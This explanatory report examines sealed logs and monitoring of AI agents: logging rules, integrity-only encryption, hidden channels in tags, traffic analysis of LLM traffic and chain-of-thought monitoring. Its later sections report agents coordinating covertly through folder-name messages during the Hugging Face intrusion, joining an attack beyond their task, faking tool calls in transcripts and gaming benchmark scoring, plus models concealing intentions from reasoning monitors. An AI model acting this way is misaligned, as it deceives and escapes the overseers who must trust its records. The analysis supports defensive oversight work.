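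The requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amending regulation postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by a year. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. Many agents will never fall under Article 12. For example, a law firm's assistant that summarises contracts and pays translators is probably not a high-risk system.

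Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, will set out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, with a model of the information to record. Its published summary mentions neither tamper evidence nor an independent record. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and the final draft entered its approval stage on 28 August 2026. A catalogue entry for the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists its publication date as 14 June 2027. European standards bodies are preparing their own logging standard, prEN 18229-1, which was still under approval at the end of September 2026.

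The IETF's draft on agent identity is more specific about seals. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) began as an individual proposal and was later adopted by an IETF working group. Under the working group's version, which replaced the original in September, audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". The capitals mark a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the draft, but it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. An operator could meet this requirement with an HMAC chain, and the chain would still verify if the harness had left out half of the agent's actions.

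| Rule | What it asks of logs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems can record events automatically | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Common capabilities, requirements and information model | Final draft, in approval since August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, as part of a European framework for trustworthy AI | Under approval in September 2026 |
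| IETF draft on agent identity | Tamper-evident records with seven minimum fields | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
| IETF draft on records of agent execution | Tamper-evident records in which omissions are detectable | Individual proposal |

Kuan told Zorz that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging while the agent runs, and that insurers have started to ask about it. These demands will probably make sealed logs more common, but they may also encourage buyers to accept a valid seal as proof that a log is complete.

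To prevent this, Zhao proposes that standards ask each operator to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The IETF draft on records of agent execution comes closest to this. It calls for complete evidence, with "omissions detectable", kept by someone other than the operator. Independent storage alone cannot make omissions detectable. If the operator decides which records to send, the outside party can protect every record it receives and still never learn about the fourth email.

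## Authentication without secrecy, from treaty sensors to network protocols

The need for records that a suspicious party can read but not alter arose in the 1970s, over a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The United States would bury seismic sensors in the Soviet Union to detect underground explosions, and the Soviet Union would presumably do the same in the United States. Engineers could apparently make the sensors tamperproof, according to Adleman and Rivest (1978) in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*, but a host country that could replace the transmissions might hide a test by sending false readings.

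The sensor's owner could encrypt the transmissions, but then the host could not tell whether the sensor was sending seismic readings or the results of spying. Secrecy was contentious in arms control generally. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, barred them from encrypting missile-test data where this would impede verification.

With AI agents, the auditor needs unaltered data, as the sensor's owner does, and the monitor wants to read everything that goes out, as the host does.

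### The trouble with one shared key

Simmons (1986), in *The Practice of Authentication*, uses the term "authentication without secrecy" for cases where the opponent knows what a message says but should not be able to replace it unnoticed. One of his examples has only two possible readings and four possible messages. Adapted to a sensor with a one-digit tag, it looks like this:

| Key | Valid message for calm ground | Valid message for a tremor |
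|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet 0 | tremor 0 |
| 2 | quiet 0 | tremor 1 |
| 3 | quiet 1 | tremor 0 |
| 4 | quiet 1 | tremor 1 |

The owner and the sensor secretly share one of the four keys. If the sensor sends "tremor 0", the host can read "tremor" and work out that the key is 1 or 3. To report calm ground instead, the host has to guess between "quiet 0" and "quiet 1", so the owner has an even chance of catching the forgery. A tag of realistic length makes a correct guess practically impossible.

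But the host objects that, without the key, it cannot tell whether the digit is a genuine tag or other information that the sensor is sending home. Giving the host the key would let it check the digit, but would also let it forge readings, as any holder of a MAC key can.

Under one proposal, the host would record the encrypted transmissions and the owner would hand over each month's key at the end of the month, so that the host could confirm the sensor had sent only legitimate data. This resembles TESLA, in which a sender publishes its keys after a delay, except that here the delay protects the owner and the host has to wait. Adleman and Rivest report that a month was apparently too long to wait, and that exchanging keys more often made managing them unacceptably risky. If the sensor had sent its readings in plain text with a tag, the host would have had less to take on trust, because it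 could have read them immediately and waited only to check the tag.

A system with two keys removes the dilemma. The sensor holds one key, K(E), for encrypting, and the host and the owner both have the other, K(D), for decrypting:

C = E(K(E), M)

M = D(K(D), C)

M is the reading and C the transmission. The host can decrypt every transmission immediately but can't compute K(E) from K(D), so it can read the sensor's messages but not write them. Simmons, quoted in *Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015), says that in either system the host decrypts the message and compares it with what it expected. With two keys, it can do this before the exchange rather than only afterward, as with one key.

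The two-key system still favours the owner, which generated the keys and might have kept a copy of K(E). The owner could then invent a tremor and accuse the host of a test. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons solved this by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the one it contributed. A forgery then escapes detection only if all the parties collude, and no party can discredit the data by acting alone. The data can also convince an outside arbiter.

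An agent log could likewise require both the harness and a device supplied by the auditor to sign every entry. Neither the law firm nor the auditor could then rewrite entry 3 alone. The device would still sign a false entry if the harness submitted one.

All these designs keep a secret key in a device on the host's territory. Pierson and Robertson call such systems brittle, because anyone who extracts the key defeats the whole authentication mechanism. An operator's harness has the same weakness, since it runs on the premises of the party whose conduct is in question.

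### Hidden information in a tag

If a message has several valid tags, the sender can hide information from the host in the choice of tag. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, credits Simmons with discovering this possibility, which Simmons named the subliminal channel.

A quantity in Simmons's 1986 paper gives the size of the opening:

H(M | E, S)

This is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the transmitted message M for someone who already knows the key E and the reading S. If every reading had two equally likely valid tags, it would be one bit, and with 256 it would be eight. Simmons was interested in this freedom to choose among valid tags because it can make forgery harder, but a sender would also need it to hide a message.

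HMAC gives the sender no choice of tag. It uses no random input, so there is exactly one correct tag for a given key and string of bytes. A monitor who holds the key recomputes all 32 bytes and rejects anything else. This requires that the key be fixed in advance and that the sender not be free to pick a nonce. If a harness sealed entries with GMAC and chose its own random nonces, each entry would have many valid tags. Using a counter for the nonce would leave only one. A monitor without the key cannot tell a genuine tag from any other 32 random-looking bytes, so she cannot rule anything out.

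A sender can still hide information in the content of a message, and this matters much more for agents than it did for seismic sensors. A sensor's host had some idea of what a genuine reading should look like, for example from its own instruments nearby. Nobody knows in advance how an agent will phrase an email to outside counsel, since the same request can take countless forms. A sender can also hide information in the timing of messages, which Desmedt notes that digital methods do not address. A deterministic tag therefore closes a small hidden channel but leaves the much larger one in the content open. The harness normally computes the tag without the model's involvement, so the channel in the tag matters only to someone who distrusts the harness or the operator.

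Digital signatures are worse than HMAC at preventing hidden messages. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. Ed25519 specifies how to compute that number from the message and the private key, but a verifier who has only the public key can't check whether the signer followed the rule. A monitor with a MAC key can be sure that the tag hides nothing, but it could also forge entries. Using signatures instead prevents the monitor from forging entries, but it then has to trust that the signer hid nothing in the random part.

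Desmedt proposed a way to authenticate messages while limiting what the sender can hide in the exchange. A warden, such as the host country, stands between the sender and the receiver. The receiver checks that a message is genuine by asking random questions that only the real sender can answer. The warden mixes its own random values into the answers so that none of the sender's choices survive, but the receiver can still check the answers. A sender can still convey one bit by deliberately making the exchange fail, but the warden sees this happen.

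The exchange convinces only the receiver at the time, so it would not help an auditor who opened the log months later. Desmedt extended the method to signatures, which can still be checked later, but conceded that this version was less practical. He also saw a use for the method in international banking, because some countries did not allow banks to encrypt their messages. Those banks could have authenticated their messages without giving the authorities reason to suspect hidden content.

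### How test-ban monitoring chose its seals

Treaty monitoring adopted public-key methods anyway. In May 1996, four months before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, Draelos recommended public-key authentication for treaties that many countries monitor together. Draelos made the recommendation in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and also advised authenticating the data at all critical stations. Sandia had already developed a signing module, which Draelos described in *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992).

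The large number of countries is a strong reason to use signatures. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, and 182 states had signed it by April 2011, according to Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*. If every state wanted to check every station without being able to deceive the others, MACs would require 58,422 separate keys, one for each pair of state and station. Each message would carry 182 tags, or 5,824 bytes with HMAC-SHA-256. Signatures would require only 321 key pairs and one signature per message.

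Signatures require a trustworthy way to create and distribute keys. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (1997), Craft designed one based on certificates, which are signed statements of who owns a public key. The CTBTO, which runs the network, now works in a similar way. Its course *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, scheduled for April 2026, was to teach station staff to generate key pairs and install certificates. Seismic stations also report whether the lid of the equipment vault is open, because a signature would not reveal that somebody had climbed in and disturbed the seismometer.

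The same question arises in on-site inspections, where inspectors collect readings on tablets and send them to a server. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, compared HMAC with ECDSA signatures. HMAC was faster and needed no certificates, but signatures prevented an inspector from later denying a reading. They suggested HMAC for large volumes of routine data, with frequent key changes, and signatures for critical evidence. Their proposal is not CTBTO policy, but an agent log could sensibly follow it by using HMAC tags for file reads and signatures for payments.

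Mukhortova and Afonin also suggest signatures that only chosen parties, such as the CTBTO and the inspected state, can verify. An inspector could convert such a signature into an ordinary one if the public needed to see it, for instance as protection against blackmail. In the usual designs, however, the chosen verifier could have produced the signature herself, so until it is converted, it is no more convincing to others than a MAC.

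*Novel Authentication* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a warhead-monitoring device that combines the two kinds of key. The device checks that data comes from genuine sensors, signs it and passes it to the host first. The host can review the data and, if necessary, remove sensitive parts before forwarding it, and the monitoring party can still trust what it receives.

### TLS with the encryption left out

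Network protocols can separate integrity from confidentiality in the same way. TLS normally encrypts each message as well as authenticating it. Cam-Winget and Visoky, in *TLS 1.3 Authentication and Integrity-Only Cipher Suites* (2022), also known as RFC 9150, define two variants that only authenticate. After the usual handshake, each record that the client or server sends has this form:

record = text ‖ HMAC(write_key, nonce ‖ header ‖ text)

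The text is the message itself, followed by one byte for its type and optional padding. The handshake provides a separate write key for each direction. The nonce combines another value from the handshake with the record's number. Each side counts the records itself, so the check fails if a record is missing, repeated or out of order. The header includes the record's length. With SHA-256, a 300-byte message without padding becomes a 338-byte record, because the type adds one byte, the tag 32 and the header five.

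The count determines the nonce, so each record has exactly one valid tag. The sender may still add padding, but the padding is unencrypted. Almost everything else is unencrypted too, including the client and server certificates, which TLS 1.3 would normally encrypt.

Cam-Winget and Visoky describe five uses:

| Use | What an observer can read | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
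| Factory robots | The movements of an arm that paints car bodies | Cause physical damage |
| Clock updates for machinery | The time | Halt the machinery or damage it |
| Alarms from industrial sensors | A temperature outside its limits, for example | Set off false alarms or cover up an attack |
| Railway control | The position that a set of points should take | Derail a train |
| Civil aviation | Flight routes, weather and messages between pilots and controllers | Put an aircraft on the wrong course |

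In each case, Cam-Winget and Visoky consider the information harmless to reveal but dangerous to alter. Some of the devices also have little memory or processing power, so leaving out encryption may help, although they acknowledge that the benefit depends on the hardware.

The railway case is the closest to an agent log. A controller sends commands to the equipment that moves the points, the movable rails where a track divides. Anyone standing beside a tram line can see which way the points are set, so the commands are hardly secret. Railways must also record safety-related traffic, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, and a third party must be able to extract the commands from the recording after an accident. Cam-Winget and Visoky state that railways can meet this requirement only with ciphers that authenticate without encrypting.

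"Only" is too strong, because a railway could also give investigators a key to encrypted traffic, or the controller could keep its own plain-text log. But that log would be the controller's own record of what it sent, just as a harness's log is the harness's own record. A recorder on the line is a second writer because it captures the commands themselves, and it needs no secret when the traffic is unencrypted.

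Because the recorder has no key, it can store the tags but cannot check them, and TLS software normally discards its write keys when a connection ends. If nobody has kept the keys, investigators can read every command in the recording but cannot use the tags to show that the controller sent it. Anyone who has kept them could have forged the recording. The recorder therefore needs to apply its own seal as the traffic arrives, and preferably to lodge a checkpoint with an outsider.

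### Why the IETF did not endorse it

Unusually for a document about TLS, RFC 9150 describes an approach that "is not endorsed by the IETF and does not have IETF consensus". It appeared only for information, so that those who want the method can implement it compatibly. Bortzmeyer (2022), in *RFC 9150 : TLS 1.3 Authentication and Integrity-Only Cipher Suites*, writes that publication was difficult because many people feared that others would use the method without understanding the risks. He advises readers who are unsure what they are doing to keep encrypting.

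Even the examples that seem harmless can leak valuable information. Bortzmeyer points out that an eavesdropper might reverse-engineer a process from a robotic arm's commands. Cam-Winget and Visoky accept that the same arm may reveal nothing valuable in one factory and a trade secret in another, so they require a threat analysis before each use. They also require software to leave the method off until an administrator enables it.

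The most important rule for agents is that nobody may use these variants to send data that needs confidentiality. This excludes passwords, and Cam-Winget and Visoky specifically mention bearer tokens, which are strings that give access to whoever presents them. They warn that web applications may assume the connection is confidential.

Agents' web requests usually carry such tokens. A harness commonly sends one to the model provider with each call, and under the Model Context Protocol's 2025 authorisation rules, a client that has obtained a token must include it in every web request to a tool. Suppose the law firm's harness sent entry 5, the payment to the translators, to the bank over integrity-only TLS. An intruder on the network could not change the amount of 1200 euros, but he could copy the token, open his own connection and order a second payment, and every tag on both connections would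 be correct.

An operator could keep the tokens out of the readable traffic by having a gateway hold all the credentials, as *aiAuthZ* recommends for other reasons. The harness would send the gateway a request without a token and identify itself with a certificate. The gateway would then add the token and forward the request over an encrypted connection. The connection between the harness and the gateway could be integrity-only, so a monitor on the internal network could read it without a key. Everyone else on that network could read it too, which rules out this design for a law firm's contracts, but it might be acceptable for an agent that works only with public data.

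### Readable packets with IPsec

IPsec, a set of protocols that protects traffic between machines or whole networks, has offered integrity without encryption since the 1990s. It works on packets, the small units in which the Internet carries data, and applications don't need to know about it. IPsec has two main ways of leaving packets readable:

- The *Authentication Header* adds a tag that covers the packet's contents and the parts of its address information that should not change on the way. Many networks do change addresses, because several machines share one public address, and the check then fails.
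- *ESP with null encryption* uses the format that normally carries encrypted packets but leaves the data as it is. Its tag does not cover the outer addresses, so it copes better with such networks. The usual HMAC-SHA-256 version shortens the tag to 128 bits, and a GMAC version also exists.

The IETF requires every implementation of ESP to support the integrity-only option, in contrast to its position on RFC 9150. The difference probably reflects people's expectations more than cryptography, since web software relies on TLS to hide its tokens, whereas IPsec administrators choose the protection for each connection.

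An ESP packet's header doesn't show whether the contents are encrypted, because the two machines settle this between themselves when they set up the connection. A monitoring program may therefore fail to recognise packets it could read. In 2010 the IETF published an additional header that marks unencrypted packets, and a set of rules for recognising unmarked ones by their contents.

IPsec does not make encrypted applications readable either. If the harness contacts the bank over ordinary TLS, the IPsec packets contain TLS records, and the monitor cannot read the payment. Removing TLS would expose the token again.

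### Signing the request itself

The tags in TLS and IPsec protect data in transit. The receiving software discards them after checking them, so a log that stores only the request does not include them. A sender can instead attach a seal to the request itself, so that the seal can still be checked after the connection closes.

HTTP Message Signatures, an Internet standard from 2024, does this for web requests. The sender lists the parts of the request that it wants to protect, writes their names and values in a fixed format, and computes a seal over the result. For the payment in entry 5, the sealed parts could be:

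| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Method | POST, the usual method for submitting data |
| Server and path | bank.example, /payments |
| Fingerprint of the body | The SHA-256 hash of the text that names the payee and the amount |
| Time | 10:06:30, with the date |
| Key identifier | The key of the law firm's agent |

The standard allows both HMAC and digital signatures. With HMAC, the bank could forge the request, so a signature is better if the firm and the bank might end up in court. If the bank stored the signed request, it could show what the firm's agent had asked for, which it could not do with its account statement alone.

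Letting the sender choose which parts to sign is also a risk. The signature protects the body only if the sender includes the body's fingerprint among the signed parts and the receiver compares it with the body that arrived. If either step is skipped, an intruder could change 1200 to 9200 and the signature would still verify. The bank should fix a list of required parts and refuse any request that leaves one out. It should also reject any request it has already processed, because a copied request still has a valid signature.

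A signed request need not contain a secret. Amazon's cloud services have for years had customers derive a signing key from a secret key, compute an HMAC over the request, and send the HMAC with the request, but neither key. A monitor who reads the request can see what the agent asked for, but neither she nor an intruder who breaks into her system gets a password or key that could be used to make a different request.

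Services that require tokens can limit the damage from theft with DPoP, a 2023 standard that ties a token to a private key. The client uses the key to sign a short proof for each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The proof covers the request's HTTP method and URL but not its body, so someone could still change an amount in the body without invalidating the proof.

| Method | What the seal covers | Can an auditor check it months later? | Can a monitor on the network read the request? |
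|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity-only TLS | Every record on one connection | Only with a recording and the session's keys | Yes |
| Integrity-only IPsec | Every packet between two machines or networks | Only with a recording and the session's keys | Yes, unless the application encrypts it |
| Signed web request | The parts that the sender listed | Yes, if somebody stored the request and she has the right key | Only if the connection is not encrypted |

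For most agents, signed requests are the most useful of the three, because they give an auditor evidence she can keep and they work over ordinary encrypted connections. The law firm would need such a connection for its payments and contracts even if its requests carried no tokens. The encryption would prevent a monitor who watches only the network between the firm and the bank from reading the request or the signature.

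## What a monitor of agents loses when traffic is encrypted

How much a monitor loses to encryption depends on where it reads the traffic. TLS encrypts data between two programs, but both programs handle that data unencrypted, so a monitor that reads it at either end loses nothing. A monitor on the network between them can see only how much data passes, when, and in which direction.

### Three places to read from

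Inside the harness, a monitor reads every tool call before any program encrypts it and every result after decryption, so for entry 3 she sees the recipient and the attachment. However, she depends on the harness to show her these calls and results accurately. She may also miss traffic that never reaches the model. If an agent runs a command that starts another program, the harness receives the command but not what that program later sends.

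A gateway between the harness and the outside world decrypts each request, reads it and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. The firm's mail gateway and the proxy between harness and model both work this way. For other web traffic, the operator has to make the agent's machine accept the gateway's certificate in place of the real server's. Some programs accept only the certificate they expect, so the operator must either block them or let their traffic through unread.

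A monitor on the network path, for example at the firm's internet provider, has no keys to decrypt the traffic, but she can see the server's address, usually its name, and the size, time and direction of each packet.

Agents can also add a second layer, end-to-end encryption, with a key that only their two messaging programs share. The gateway can remove the outer layer, TLS, but cannot decrypt the message inside.

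| Where the monitor reads | With ordinary TLS | If the agents also encrypt end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Tool calls, arguments and results | The same, including messages before encryption and after decryption |
| At the gateway | Requests and responses in full | Who contacted which service, when, and how much they sent |
| On the network path | Server, sizes, times and directions | Server, sizes, times and directions |

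The monitor inside the harness can still read the messages, because a model normally cannot use an encrypted message until some program decrypts it and the harness passes the text to the model. End-to-end encryption therefore matters most to an operator who distrusts its own harness, or whose agents start programs that communicate on their own. Integrity-only TLS, the method in RFC 9150, would let the monitor on the network path read everything, but anyone else on that path could read it too.

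### Why the monitor needs the arguments

The case for giving a monitor readable content rests on three premises:

1. The harm in an agent's action often lies in its arguments, such as the recipient of an email, and not in the choice of tool.
2. A monitor can tell a harmful action from a harmless one only if something she observes differs between them.
3. When encryption hides the arguments, everything she can still observe may be the same in both cases.

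It follows that she must be able to read the arguments to judge such actions.

The harm in a tool call can lie in its arguments. *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has the task of emailing meeting agendas and that the experimenters have also told to leak a secret key. It leaks the key with the same email tool that it uses for the agendas, and an outside address among the recipients reveals the leak. A monitor can sometimes spot trouble without seeing the arguments. If an agent has no authority to pay anyone, the name of a payment tool is enough to raise an alarm, and a jump from five calls a minute to 600 is suspicious whatever the calls contain.

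The second premise is the principle behind Zhao's proof about auditors: identical evidence has to lead to an identical verdict. Whether encryption really leaves identical evidence is easy to test with two emails:

| | Email to counsel | Email to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | send_email | send_email |
| Recipient | counsel@example.org | editors@example.com |
| Length of the address | 19 characters | 19 characters |
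| Attachment | summary.pdf | summary.pdf |
| Request, without the attachment | 300 bytes | 300 bytes |
| The same request inside TLS | 322 bytes | 322 bytes |
| Server that receives it | The firm's mail gateway | The firm's mail gateway |

TLS 1.3 normally adds 22 bytes to a message, whatever the message contains. A monitor between the harness and the mail gateway therefore sees the same thing whether the email is going to the press or to counsel. If she stops one, she must also stop the other. Someone watching beyond the mail gateway might see it connect to a different mail server for each email, but not if both recipients use the same email company. A monitor at the gateway or inside the harness can read the recipient's address.

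Reading it may not settle the matter, because the firm could have approved a statement to the press. She would then need the approval record too.

By this argument, the monitor needs readable content, but the content has to cross the network unencrypted only if she cannot read it anywhere else. An operator can usually read it elsewhere, though an outside regulator might not be able to.

### What outsiders learn from size and timing

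The two emails above are identical in size by design. Most traffic varies much more, and researchers can infer a surprising amount from the variation. Pouryousef and colleagues, whose work appears below, describe everything their observer has as a list:

F = {(t₁, s₁, d₁), (t₂, s₂, d₂), …}

Here t is a packet's time, s its size and d its direction.

Language models are especially exposed because they produce text in small pieces, called tokens, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that TLS hides a token's content but adds a constant number of bytes to it, so the packet's size reveals the token's length. An attacker can train a second model to find sentences that fit a series of token lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), earlier researchers reconstructed 27% of responses this way and inferred the topic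 of 53%. *NetEcho* (2025) aims to recover whole conversations. It also explains that grouping several tokens in one packet helps the defender because the observer learns only their combined length.

McDonald and Bar Or tried to detect a single topic, the legality of money laundering, among 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested 28 models, and for 17 of them their classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found and the share of alarms that were correct. Padding the packets, grouping tokens and inserting extra packets each reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

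Two other teams studied agents as well as simple questions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and 2,838 runs by teams of agents. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic between users and 50 agents.

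| What the observer infers | Accuracy | Random guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is answering | 97.7% | 10% | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| Which of six kinds of question the user asked | 76.7%, or 67.4% from the responses alone | 16.7% | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| Which of ten kinds of task a team of agents is doing | Up to 90.7% | 10% | Pouryousef and colleagues |
| Which of five kinds of behaviour an agent shows | 94.1% | 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
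| Which of 50 agents the user has | 86.7% | 2% | Zhang and colleagues |

Agents leave recognisable traffic patterns because their work has stages. A web search produces a burst of traffic, then a pause, then the summary, while a request for an image ends in one large transfer. Zhang and colleagues could also guess a person's occupation from a record of which agents that person uses. The correct occupational group, out of twelve, was among their top three guesses for 69.1% of real users.

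These accuracies come from laboratories, where the observer usually has examples of every possible answer, and they fall when conditions change. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on agents that coordinated in one way and tested it on agents that coordinated in another, its accuracy dropped from 83 to 52%. False alarms are a further problem when the target is rare. McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 of the models, an observer could find 5 to 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. But they had only 11,716 background questions. Even if none of these had raised a false alarm, the true rate could be about one in 4,000, which would mean two or three false alarms for every conversation about money laundering, including those the observer missed.

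Even at their best, these methods identify only a kind of activity. An observer may learn with 90% confidence that a team of agents is analysing contracts, but not whom they email the results to. Outsiders can therefore get useful hints about clients' business from the law firm's encrypted traffic, while a monitor gets almost nothing it can use to judge entry 3.

Metadata is more useful for finding agents than for judging what they do. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a rule for finding agents that employees run without permission, which raises an alarm when a program looks up a model provider's address and then starts a command line. The rule doesn't need message content, but it misses agents inside virtual machines or in the cloud.

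### Actions alone, or the model's reasoning too

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, so a monitor can read it alongside the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, argues that this text can expose misbehaviour that the actions alone would not. Models often state what they are doing, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If somebody had planted such an instruction in the translators' invoice, entry 5 would show an unfamiliar payee, and the monitor would learn from the reasoning how it got there.

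Experiments since then support the claim. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning. Access helped when an agent mentioned a hidden task in its reasoning but left no trace of it in its tool calls. In the study's main setting, monitors still saw only the actions, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing.

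*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models that make several passes over text before writing each token. Monitors given only the actions scored much lower overall than those given the reasoning, but results on individual tasks were erratic. On a legal task, the action-only score for the smaller model fell from 93% to 32% as the number of passes rose from four to eight, while the score for the larger model rose from 96% to 99%. These swings make it risky to extrapolate from two small models to large ones.

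Shan and colleagues measured prevention instead of detection. Their monitor could question an agent about what it had just done, but could not block its actions. They gave five agents ten tasks, each with a harmful extra objective. Agents that expected live oversight but were not questioned achieved this objective in 46.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% when the monitor asked questions. Across three monitors, questioning helped less when the monitor saw only the agents' actions than when it also saw their reasoning. The experimenters had told the agents to write this reasoning, so it may not match how the agents reached their decisions. The questions also came after each action, so they could not undo one such as sending an email.

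In all these experiments, even the monitors with the least access could read the tools' names and arguments, so the results show what reasoning adds to a readable record of actions. A monitor on the network path would have been able to read far less.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that AI developers regularly publish this difference between monitors with and without access to the reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already report some version of it, but their tasks and measures vary too much for a direct comparison.

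### Reasoning that the customer cannot read

A monitor inside the harness can read only what the model's provider sends, and providers often withhold the full reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each step of reasoning that customers receive from its Gemini models always comes with a "signature" and sometimes with a readable summary. Google defines the signature as an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state, so it is not a digital signature that lets anyone check a readable text. Google Cloud warns that a request fails if the customer does not send back the required signatures, even when the model is set to think as little as possible.

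OpenAI and Anthropic had similar arrangements in 2025. Both gave customers readable summaries of the reasoning, along with encrypted reasoning that customers could store and return. An operator that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines can record the reasoning in full.

The harness may therefore have to keep text that neither it nor the monitor can read. An HMAC tag over the encrypted block would let an auditor check later that nobody had changed it, but the auditor still couldn't read it. The summary is readable but incomplete, and the customer can't compare it with the original.

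Davies and Bearman give two reasons for keeping a model's full reasoning secret. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, instead of publishing the reasoning. A monitor at an ordinary law firm would gain nothing directly from this.

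### Private channels for agents

End-to-end encryption for agents made the news in January 2026, soon after the launch of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post and people may only watch. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now*, some agents noticed that people were sharing their conversations elsewhere and suggested an encrypted platform that people couldn't see. One agent claimed to have built it, but the site it linked to seemed to be empty.

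A researcher traced the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). Two led to human accounts that were marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Kahn also points out ordinary explanations for genuine posts of this kind: models learn from science fiction and from forums where people constantly ask to continue in private, and users may have told their agents what to write.

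Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents want secrecy. They can clearly have it, though, because any agent that can run programs can run encryption software. At least one product, ClaudeConnect, offers agents private communication. An agent belonging to ClaudeConnect's creator advertised the product on Moltbook and disclosed the connection.

Moltbook also showed a benefit and a risk of readable traffic. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. Analysts could not have found these in end-to-end encrypted messages. But the security firm Wiz found an unprotected Moltbook database that exposed private messages and 1.5 million access keys for online services.

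### What investigators could read after the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, left an unusually large readable record. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared software store by writing them as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) analysed over 70,000 of these messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined its investigation.

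| What METR established | Which records made it possible |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Messages and transcripts |
| Agents posted stolen credentials on 10 July, and a day later could run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers | Messages, with times that METR partly reconstructed |
| One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active | The text of the messages |
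| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored, not to steal answers | The reasoning |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway | The reasoning |

If the agents had encrypted their messages, an investigator with only the message board could have counted the messages sent each hour, but could not have told an assignment from a stolen password. METR would still have had the transcripts, which contain what each agent read and wrote. Hugging Face had no transcripts because the agents ran at OpenAI. A victim that does not run the agents therefore loses the most information when they encrypt their messages.

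In the exercises, an agent proved its success by submitting a secret string that the benchmark computed with HMAC. The agents worked out these strings within hours because the benchmark used a default seed.

Even this record had gaps. Some agents communicated through other channels, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity and the time of each action, which METR had to estimate. To measure the gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it because of their gaps. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so that the record showed one command while another ran, and a tag on those entries would still have verified. All the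 faked calls METR found were small tests.

The volume of transcripts was itself a problem, and the three investigators, who had six days, used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents to read them. METR describes these agents as often unreliable and found the messages hard to interpret without context. Outsiders also have to rely partly on METR's reading, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of the original reasoning and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

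Nobody stopped the attack in time, but encryption was not the reason. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity but was not running. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. OpenAI is judging its own safeguards here, but the claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly.

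### Readable text need not be candid

A monitor who can read everything may still be misled. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning during training pressures the model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. For example, if a developer penalised every mention of a shortcut, the model might keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them, and a monitor who counted only the admitted shortcuts would wrongly report a great improvement.

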